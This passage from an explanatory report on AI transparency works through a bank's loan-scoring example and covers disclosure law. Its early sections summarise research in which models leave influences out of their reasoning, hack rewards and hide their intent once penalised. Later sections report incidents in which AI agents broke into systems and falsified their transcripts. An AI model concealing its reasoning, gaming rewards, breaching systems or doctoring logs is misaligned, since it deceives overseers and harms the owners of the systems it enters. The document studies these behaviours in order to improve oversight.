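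A language model produces an explanation of its decision the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. Training may make the explanation plausible without making it an accurate account of how the model reached the decision. An assistant could write "the applicant's debt is high relative to her income" when the deciding factor was her postcode.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer without examining the model's internals. As in counterfactual explanation, they change something in the input and see whether the answer changes. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions what they changed.

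*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were innocuous, such as a user's own opinion, while others gave the model information it wasn't supposed to have. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they omitted the hint than when they mentioned it.

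The researchers then trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the problem. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These hints were artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasoning without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking models ordinary questions in pairs, such as whether one place is further south than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes contradicted themselves by answering yes to both, and often gave a plausible argument for each answer. In this test the problem was rare in the best models of the time. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length, compared with 13% for GPT-4o-mini.

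Other results are more encouraging. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model's written reasoning is more revealing when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can answer an easy question first and justify the answer afterwards, but on a sufficiently hard question the text is part of the calculation, like working on paper, and leaving out important steps would spoil the result. In their experiments, models could hide what they were doing on such tasks only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI similarly found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning exposed misbehaviour better than watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

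This is reassuring for someone supervising an agent on a long and difficult task, although newer models such as GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor in this way. It's much less reassuring for the bank, because weighing an income against a debt is easy for a current model, which could take a postcode into account without mentioning it. The loan decision is therefore more like the hint experiments than the hard tasks.

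### How training can make explanations worse

Penalising a model for undesirable written reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable explanation of its behaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without writing working code. The model often wrote openly that it intended to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it cheated less at first, but with enough training it learned to keep cheating while leaving its intentions out of the text.

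Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

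The Google result is valuable because it arose by accident, from a mistake that was easy to make, while the company was training its own models. It comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models, but the effect is in the same direction as the one OpenAI found when it tested for it deliberately.

A bank could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose its compliance team grades the loan assistant's explanations and the supplier trains the assistant on those grades. If the team marks down every explanation that mentions a postcode, the assistant may learn to stop using postcodes or only to stop mentioning them, and the team could not tell which from the explanations alone.

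The bank would do better to test the decisions. Because a language model's answers can vary from run to run, the bank could submit the same application 200 times with one postcode and 200 times with another. If the assistant recommended refusal 60 times with the first postcode and 90 times with the second, the postcode almost certainly had an effect, even if the assistant's reasoning didn't mention it. This test finds only the influences that somebody thinks to look for, but it doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty.

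In a simpler arrangement, the scoring formula makes the decision and the language model only drafts the letter. A member of staff or an ordinary program could then check each draft against the figures. If a draft cited the applicant's short time in her job, the bank would know this was false, because the formula uses only income and debt. If a US bank instead let the model decide and copied the model's explanation into the adverse action notice, it would be certifying reasons it had little basis for believing.

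## What should be disclosed about how a system was developed?

An explanation of a single decision takes the model as given, including the half point that the bank's formula deducts for every thousand euros of debt. That number came from the development process, so judging whether it is reasonable requires records of how the formula was developed.

### A record for each stage

| Stage | What to record | What someone can then check |
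|---|---|---|
| Data origin and rights | the source and dates of each dataset, and the licence or legal basis for using it | whether the supplier had the right to use the data, and whether the people in it resemble today's applicants |
| Human labelling | who labelled the data, their instructions, and how often they disagreed | what the model learned to predict |
| Design choices | the inputs, the goal of training, and the alternatives that the team rejected | whether a simpler model would have done, or whether an input stands in for ethnicity |
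| Computing power | the number of operations, the hardware and the energy | whether certain laws apply, and part of the environmental cost |
| Testing | the test data, the metrics and all the results, including bad ones | whether the supplier's error rates hold up |
| Approval for release | who signed off, on what evidence and with what reservations | who is responsible, and whether they knew about a problem |
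| Monitoring | error rates and complaints after release | whether performance has got worse |
| Changes | each version, its date, the reason for it and the new tests | which version made a decision, and whether anyone had tested it |
| Incidents | what happened, when staff noticed and what they did | whether the same fault has come back |

Labelling the data for a credit model requires someone to decide what counts as failing to repay. This decision is easy to overlook because whether a past borrower repaid seems to be a plain fact. One supplier might use 90 days of arrears and another a single missed payment, and their models would refuse different people even if they were trained on the same loans.

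The amount of computing power hardly matters for the bank's small model, but several laws use it to define which developers they cover. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. People outside the company need a record of both numbers to tell whether a model is over the threshold.

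An internal OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, public data doesn't confirm whether that model exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law, so outsiders can't tell whether the law covers it.

### Tracing one refusal

Good traceability lets the bank follow a decision back through these records. If the applicant complains in June about her refusal in March, the bank can find the log entry for her application, which records an income of 40 and debts of 20 (in thousands of euros), a credit record dated 28 February, version 4 of the model, a score of 26, a cut-off of 30 and no intervention by a loan officer.

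The bank should check the inputs first. If she paid off a car loan of 8 in January, she owed only 12 in March and should have scored 20 + 0.4 × 40 − 0.5 × 12 = 30, which is just enough. The credit agency was slow to update her file, and the bank can correct the decision without looking further into the model.

If the debt figure was right, the next thing to check is the version of the system. The supplier's change record shows that version 4 replaced version 3 on 1 March and raised the deduction for debt from 0.3 to 0.5. Under version 3 she would have scored 20 + 16 − 6 = 30 and got the loan. That doesn't prove the update was a mistake, since the new deduction may predict repayment better.

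To find out, the bank asks the supplier how it trained version 4. The supplier had added loans from 2024, and its labelling instructions treated any missed payment as a default. But in 2024 a fault in the bank's payment system made thousands of direct debits fail, mostly for customers with several loans. The model therefore learned that debt was riskier than it was. Nobody could have discovered this from the refusal letter or the formula, and the error probably affected many other applicants.

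The trace works only if the version number in the bank's log matches the one in the supplier's files and the supplier keeps version 3 after replacing it. Data protection law may require the supplier to delete personal data from old training sets. If so, the supplier should at least keep the labelling instructions, the dates and the number of records from each source.

A similar trace wouldn't go back as far if the bank used a large language model. The bank could log the prompt, the documents supplied, the model's version and its answer, but there is no reliable way to trace an answer to particular training examples. The developer might also withdraw that version before anyone complains, so the bank couldn't run the application again. If the model can act as an agent, its logs should be kept where the model can't edit them, since some agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified their transcripts.

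### What the EU requires for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's list of technical documentation for high-risk systems covers most of the stages in the table. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare this documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the computing resources, the origin of the data, the labelling and cleaning procedures, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It must also describe changes over the system's lifetime and include a plan for monitoring it after release.

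Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. These logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and check how the deployer operates it.

The AI Act's retention periods are poorly matched. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the general minimum for logs is six months. An applicant who complains in October about a refusal in March could find complete records of how the supplier built the model but no logs of her own case. Banks must keep the logs with the records required by financial services law, which may mean keeping them for longer. An employer that uses AI to reject job applicants has no such rule to follow.

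The provider doesn't have to publish any of this documentation. Authorities can request it, and the bank receives the instructions for use described earlier, but the applicant has no right to see the technical file. The documentation duties, like the other high-risk duties, start in December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring.

### General-purpose models and their training data

Providers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

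The Model Documentation Form, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, is a template for meeting these duties. Developers use it to record the model's architecture and size, how they trained it and why they made the main design choices, where the data came from and how they selected it, and how much computation and energy training used. The form shows who may receive each item: the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. The authorities must request their items, while the companies should receive theirs without a formal investigation. For example, a bank building a loan assistant would learn the model's intended uses and the kinds of data used to train it, but not everything the AI Office could obtain.

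Developers of most free and open-source models don't have to prepare this documentation, but every provider must publish a summary of its training content. In the Commission's template, providers identify their main public datasets and the websites they scraped, and state whether they used licensed private data, customers' data or synthetic data. Larger companies list the 10% of scraped domains from which they took the most content. A newspaper can therefore find out that a developer took a lot from its website, but the owner of a small website may not find it listed, and a novelist can't look up a particular book.

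California has its own training data law, in force since 1 January 2026, for generative AI that the public can use. Developers must post a summary on their websites covering 12 categories:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the approximate number of data points
- the types of data points
- whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data
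- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
- how the developer cleaned or modified them
- when the data was collected
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) explain in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the law also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model. They think it might be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law. If the bank fine-tuned a chatbot and offered it to customers in California, it might have to publish a summary even though another company had trained the original model. The bank's loan-scoring formula isn't generative AI, so the law doesn't require the bank to disclose anything about the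 data behind it.

The categories cover more than the EU summary in some respects, such as dates and cleaning, but the law requires only a high-level account. The statement "We used publicly available internet data, some of which is protected by copyright" could be true of almost any large language model. The EU's list of domains is more useful for checking a developer's claims because an outsider can compare it with records of which crawlers visited a site.

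### Three state laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about developers of the most powerful models, often called frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned from experts, called its approach "trust but verify", and the state's law, SB 53, built on the report.

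*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that acting too early could entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
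| Who has the most duties | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | the same | the same |
| Safety framework | publish it and follow it | publish it and follow it | publish it and follow it, with a yearly independent audit |
| Report at release | yes | yes | yes |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | the same as New York |
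| Own protections for whistleblowers | yes | no | yes |

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes these similarities as an emerging national standard, because a document published for one state is available everywhere. New York moved closer to California when it amended its law in March 2026. Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the amendments kept the 72-hour deadline, which Pozza, Scott and White call a marked departure from California's 15 days. The amendments also gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so some details may still change.

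For Illinois, DLA Piper mentions a delay until 2028 only for audits, but the bill that the legislature sent to the governor also starts the safety framework requirement on 1 January 2028. The bill does not delay release reports. A large developer can therefore expect to file a disclosure statement and publish release reports in Illinois from 2027, and to publish a framework there from 2028. California already requires a framework.

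A safety framework describes how a developer manages catastrophic risks. The Illinois law defines these as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to create a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. In the framework, the developer must explain which capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does about them and how this affects the decision to release a model. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

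The penalties apply to developers that break their own frameworks, which lets a state enforce a voluntary promise. They also give a cautious company a reason to promise less, although it must still address every topic on the list.

The release report contains little about development. In Illinois, every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The report does not have to include the origin of the training data, the labelling instructions or the amount of computing power used. Anyone who wants to know about the data has to rely on California's training data law or the EU summary.

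### What the public sees

| Record | Public | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation for high-risk systems | no | on request |
| EU Model Documentation Form | no | on request |
| EU summary of training content | yes | yes |
| California's training data summary | yes | yes |
| State safety frameworks and release reports | yes, with redactions | yes |
| State reports on risks from internal use | no | summaries, normally every three months |
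| Individual incident reports to California or Illinois | no, only combined figures once a year | yes |

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A report that explains how an agent broke into a hospital could help someone repeat the attack, and a loan application shouldn't become public just because a regulator is investigating the bank. Illinois exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from freedom of information requests.

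Authorities can miss a lot when they receive only what a developer chooses to record. LawAI points out that California's SB 53 requires summaries of whatever assessments a developer makes of the risks from internal use, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. The developer also decides what to redact from the documents it publishes. In Illinois it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted original for five years, but DLA Piper finds no explicit right for the state to see an unredacted audit report.

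### When an incident stays secret

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

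A delay like this matters even when the damage is small. Until the portal's operators know about a breach, they can't look for the weakness that let the agent in, preserve the logs, check whether anyone else got in the same way, or warn patients. By September, routine deletion of old logs may have destroyed some of the evidence.

The breach was also one of several incidents. In May, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. A regulator told promptly about the first two incidents would have had grounds to ask OpenAI about its containment before the third.

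SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, and it probably didn't require a report about the Medicare breach. LawAI notes that three of the law's four categories of "critical safety incident" require physical harm or a catastrophe to have already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard for a developer to judge.

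Illinois adopted the same four categories. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it does little good if an agent can break into a government portal without triggering it. Developers have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

Even a proper report to Illinois might not have reached Australia. The report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't require the developer to contact the organisation its agent attacked.

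Other American rules fill only some of the gaps. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people about certain breaches of personal data. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if there is no breach, consumer harm or effect on investors.

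The EU's rules are broader but uncertain. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and later applied to models without being adapted. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI argues that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would leave out the Hugging Face break-in.

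The Commission interprets the duty more widely, to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, but its guidelines don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but it didn't report the RubyGems incident and hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach. The duty needs a clearer definition, because reporting under it has been uneven even within one company.

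LawAI recommends that California list observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, and require reports of these events and of near misses, whether or not anyone is harmed. This could produce many minor reports, and Ziosi and colleagues list sorting through incident information among the problems California has to solve. Still, an agent entering someone else's computer system without permission is rare and serious enough to report every time. I would add a duty to tell the owner of that computer system directly, which would have been the most useful disclosure in the Medicare case.

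A shorter deadline wouldn't be enough on its own. In Illinois the 72-hour period begins when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it may never begin for a company that doesn't monitor its agents. LawAI therefore recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

California has begun to reconsider its law. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols, and LawAI reports that the order calls for a wider definition covering loss-of-control incidents. In November, the governor announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

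### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but members of Congress have put forward several proposals:

- The draft Great American AI Act closely follows the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also require independent audits by organisations that the federal government licenses.
- A bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies, as Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported in September.
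- Another bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella quote its sponsor's description of it as a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".

The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace the state laws. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that it should, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The three frontier laws are a fairly weak example, since one framework and one release report could satisfy most of their requirements. The different incident deadlines are a nuisance, but a company can meet all of them by reporting within 72 hours. Replacing the state laws with a weaker federal one would lose more than it saved, particularly while states are still finding out which definitions work.

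None of the three state laws specifically requires developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed such a requirement in October 2026, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). LawAI wants large developers to report to California every quarter on the risks of automated AI research.

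Using AI to develop AI would add a new entry to the development record. If an AI system writes the training code, labels the data and designs the tests for its successor, a mistake in the first system could pass into the second, and the tests might miss it for the same reason. It would help to know which steps people still checked, whether a different system or team designed the safety tests, and who could stop the training run. These details would be more useful than the percentage of code that AI wrote, which would be easy to publish but wouldn't reveal much about this risk.

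## How should people be told that AI is being used?

Even complete development records don't help a loan applicant who doesn't know that software scored her. Communication needs its own planning, and it involves four tasks:

- telling people that AI is in use
- marking the text, images, audio and video that AI produced
- stating the system's limits and how uncertain its results are
- telling people how to reach a human or object to a decision

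A company can do one of these tasks well and neglect the rest. A chatbot might identify itself as AI but have no way to pass an angry customer to a member of staff. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers only the first two.

### Who has to tell whom

| Duty | Who must comply | What people should be able to learn | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive systems | provider | that they are dealing with AI | obvious cases |
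| Machine-readable marking | provider | that AI generated or altered the content, if they check | standard editing and minor changes |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | deployer | that such a system is operating on them | none of general use |
| Deepfakes | deployer | that AI generated or altered the content | lighter rules for art, satire and fiction |
| Text on matters of public interest | deployer | that AI generated or altered the text | human review with editorial responsibility |

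All five duties also have exceptions for criminal investigations.

The main guide to these duties is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but planned to adopt them formally once they were translated (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

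### Chatbots and agents

The duty for interactive systems applies when people exchange messages or actions directly with AI, as they do with customer service chatbots, voice assistants and companion apps. It doesn't apply to spam filters, or to software that a support worker consults before answering a customer. But a company can't avoid the duty just by having staff who could step in. If the chatbot writes the answers and nobody properly reviews and sends them, customers must be told.

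The provider must build the notice into the product. If a bank buys a ready-made chatbot, the supplier must do this, but a bank that develops a chatbot for its own use becomes the provider.

An AI agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Suppose a customer's agent emails the bank to negotiate a lower interest rate. The loan officer should be told that an AI agent wrote the email and which customer it represents. The agent's developer can't predict every encounter, so the European Commission expects developers to make agents identify themselves whenever they are reasonably likely to interact with a person.

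No notice is needed if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The provider works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and then considers whether an average member of that audience would realise that it uses AI. The Commission wants providers to rely on this exception only when there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, as do computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. A helpdesk chatbot doesn't, even though most people know that such chatbots exist. The bank could hardly ever call its use of AI obvious, because children, older people and people with little experience of AI may use its public chatbot.

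Several common kinds of notice are inadequate on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- the word "assistant", which could describe a person
- a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs"
- invisible marks in the chatbot's output

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are more vulnerable or more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice. A chatbot that helps someone choose a loan should therefore repeat the notice during a long conversation. It must also answer truthfully if asked whether it is a person.

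### How marks work in layers

Providers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to do this. Providers who sign the code normally use two layers of marking for images, audio, video and text in a document file.

The first layer is metadata, which is information attached to the file. It records that AI generated or altered the content, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the record. Metadata can hold a lot of detail, but a screenshot of a picture doesn't preserve it. The second layer is a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that people can't perceive. It is much harder to remove than metadata.

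Plain text can't carry metadata, only a watermark. One method makes the model slightly favour words from a secret list. Suppose ordinary writing uses listed words half the time and the watermarked model uses them 60% of the time. In a 400-word passage, ordinary text would contain about 200 listed words, give or take 10, while watermarked text would contain about 240. Software could tell these apart fairly reliably. In a 25-word message, the averages would be 12.5 and 15, and ordinary variation would hide the difference. The code therefore exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words.

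Providers must also supply a way to detect their marks. Under the code, detection is free for most users, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests. Providers may restrict detection of text watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because weak results could mislead others. People who receive a suspicious 300-word email may therefore be unable to check it themselves.

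Marks inform people only when someone checks for them. Article 50 requires people to be informed by the time they are first exposed to the content, but for marks the European Commission interprets this as when a person tries to verify the content. That is a generous interpretation, though it's hard to see how an invisible mark could inform people sooner. A missing mark is weak evidence that content wasn't made with AI, because someone may have removed the mark or used a tool that never added one. Bontcheva and colleagues consider methods for recognising unmarked AI content too immature to rely on.

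Providers don't have to mark standard editing, such as corrected grammar, or changes that keep the meaning the same. They must mark an AI summary of a news article, for example, but not an AI translation of it. The marking duty doesn't cover computer code.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

An emotion recognition system infers people's feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. A biometric categorisation system uses such data to assign people to groups, for example by age. Operators of either system must inform everyone exposed to it, including children. A shop that estimates visitors' ages from their faces could put a clear sign at every entrance.

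Article 50 doesn't require the sign to explain why the shop is using the system, though data protection law does. A notice also doesn't make the system lawful. For example, the AI Act generally prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, even when people are told about it.

### Deepfakes and published text

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented bank customer praising her loan would count, but a video of mice arguing about cheese would not. The definition applies whether or not the company meant to deceive anyone.

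The deployer has to label a deepfake visibly or audibly, and can't rely on the provider's invisible marks. Bontcheva and colleagues provide a free EU icon based on the letters "AI", with versions that add "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED". People should be able to notice the label without clicking anything. On a video, it should appear at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, because viewers may join late or see only a clip. An audio deepfake normally starts with a spoken disclaimer. In films, satire and other clearly creative work, the label can go somewhere less intrusive, such as the opening credits.

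Private individuals are exempt when they act in a purely personal capacity, even if they post a deepfake on social media. A platform that only hosts the deepfake isn't a deployer either. A private person's fake video of a politician could therefore reach millions of people without Article 50 requiring anyone to label it visibly. The company whose tool made the video must still mark it, and the EU's Digital Services Act may require a very large platform to act.

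The duty to disclose AI use in text applies when AI-generated or AI-altered text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the economy. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for publication. Checking only the spelling isn't enough, and the exception no longer holds if AI substantially rewrites the text after the editor approves it.

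An AI system may therefore have written every word of an unlabelled news article before an editor checked it. Allowing this is defensible, since readers mostly need someone to be responsible for the facts, but the requirement for an editor's check would be difficult to enforce. The code requires a publisher to describe its review process but not to document each review, so an authority investigating an article may find no record that anyone read it.

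### Deadlines, fines and compliance

Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. This extension didn't apply to chatbot notices or deepfake labels. The exemption for older high-risk systems might free the bank's scoring software from other parts of the AI Act, but it doesn't exempt an old chatbot from Article 50.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. National authorities mostly enforce the rules, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them.

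It is too early to judge compliance with the marking duty, because the later deadline passed only days ago. Outsiders can test some of it by checking whether a chatbot identifies itself or by running a new AI image through the provider's detector. They can't easily measure how often watermarks survive editing across a whole product. WITNESS (2026), a civil society organisation, proposed during the drafting of the code that signatories publish summaries of their testing and monitoring results. This would be a reasonable exchange for the easier treatment signatories receive. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to show how their own methods meet the law.

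### Designing a notice

A good notice has a first layer that tells people what they need in order to act, and a second layer with the details. On a bank's loan application form, the first layer could say: "Software decides most applications. You can ask a loan officer to review the result." A link beside it could lead to the data used, the error rates and the name of the supplier. If the right to a review appears only behind the link, the layering hides it from applicants who don't click.

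The best time for this notice is before the applicant submits the form, while she can still correct her figures or speak to someone. The bank should repeat the part about a review in the refusal letter, because few people will remember it weeks later.

Plain words and short sentences help, but a readability score can't show whether a notice works. A bank could give a draft notice to ten customers and ask what they would do next. If four of them look for the complaints address in the wrong place, the draft needs changing. The notice also has to work with a screen reader, have enough contrast for people with poor eyesight, and not rely on colour or sound alone.

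Uncertainty is usually clearer when stated as a frequency, such as "In our tests, the chatbot gave a wrong answer to 6 out of every 100 questions about fees". People can see from this what went wrong, how often and on what kind of question, whereas "The chatbot is 94% accurate" leaves them guessing what the percentage refers to.

The bank can't give an applicant every frequency she might want. It has little data on how often people with her score fail to repay, because it refuses them loans. It does know how often its loan officers reverse a refusal when they review it.

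### Rewriting a refusal

A poor refusal notice might read:

> Following an assessment using advanced analytical tools, your application did not meet our internal criteria at this time. Our services may use AI. For further information, please refer to section 14.3 of our terms and conditions.

The applicant can't tell whether software made the decision, what it was based on or whether she can do anything about it. Using the figures from the earlier example, the bank could write this instead:

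> We are not offering you the loan you applied for on 3 March. Software made this decision, and no member of staff has reviewed it. The software used your income (€40,000) and your debts (€20,000). It would have approved your application if your income had been €50,000 or your debts had been €12,000. Your debts come from a credit record dated 28 February. If you paid something off shortly before then, the record may be wrong. If you think we have made a mistake, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a loan officer to look at it again by calling the number at the top of this letter or replying by 30 April. Last year, our loan officers changed the result in 9 out of every 100 refusals they reviewed. Our website explains how the software works. You can also ask us for that explanation, or this letter, in large print.

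This version is longer, but almost every sentence helps the applicant decide what to do. The figure of 9 in 100 isn't the software's error rate, because people who ask for a review probably have better grounds than those who don't. She can still see from it that a review might succeed but isn't certain to.

Article 50 probably doesn't require the bank to send either letter. The scoring software doesn't converse with the applicant, and a private letter isn't published text, even if a language model drafted it. From December 2027, Article 26(11) will require deployers such as the bank to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. The European Commission allows companies to combine that notice with one under Article 50, which would suit a bank whose chatbot also takes loan applications. Until Article 26(11) applies, the applicant depends mainly on data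 protection law and the bank's judgment.

### Will people ignore the labels?

Critics of labelling can point to cookie banners, which most people dismiss without understanding. If an "AI" badge appears on every advertisement and help page, people may stop noticing it, even on a fake video where it matters. People also learn little about what to believe from a label that covers both a slightly altered photograph and an invented event.

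The European Commission accepts part of this argument. It warns of "banner blindness" and asks companies to adapt notices to the risk, so one notice at the start of a conversation is usually enough. It still requires notices because AI makes impersonation, fraud and manipulation cheaper, and because people need to know they are dealing with AI, and not a human loan officer for example, to decide how far to rely on it.

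Some evidence suggests that a label's design matters. Bontcheva and colleagues report that in user tests of the EU icon in several member states, people noticed all the designs, but the designs with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Noticing an icon in a test is much easier than noticing it on a phone after seeing it many times before, so the tests support adding the word but don't resolve the objection about fatigue.

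The comparison with cookie banners is weaker for some disclosure duties than for others. A cookie banner interrupts people and makes them choose, whereas a chatbot can identify itself as AI in its first sentence without asking for anything. Invisible marks can't tire anyone, and a journalist can still use them to check a video. Even a notice that most customers skip makes it harder for a company to pass its chatbot off as a person.

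Fatigue is a serious problem for visible labels on everyday content, and penalties for missing labels may make it worse. A company risks a fine for leaving out a required label but probably not for adding an unnecessary one, so cautious lawyers may recommend labelling everything. Authorities could discourage this by publishing examples of content that needs no label, as the Commission has begun to do, and by concentrating on cases where a missing label could cost somebody money or mislead voters.

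## What documents carry these disclosures, and how complete are they?

The bank's rewritten refusal letter refers applicants to a website that explains how the software works. Whoever writes that explanation can choose from several standard formats, most of which researchers and governments devised between 2018 and 2022. The formats differ mainly in whether they describe a dataset, a model, a whole product or one organisation's use of a product.

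### From datasheets to public registers

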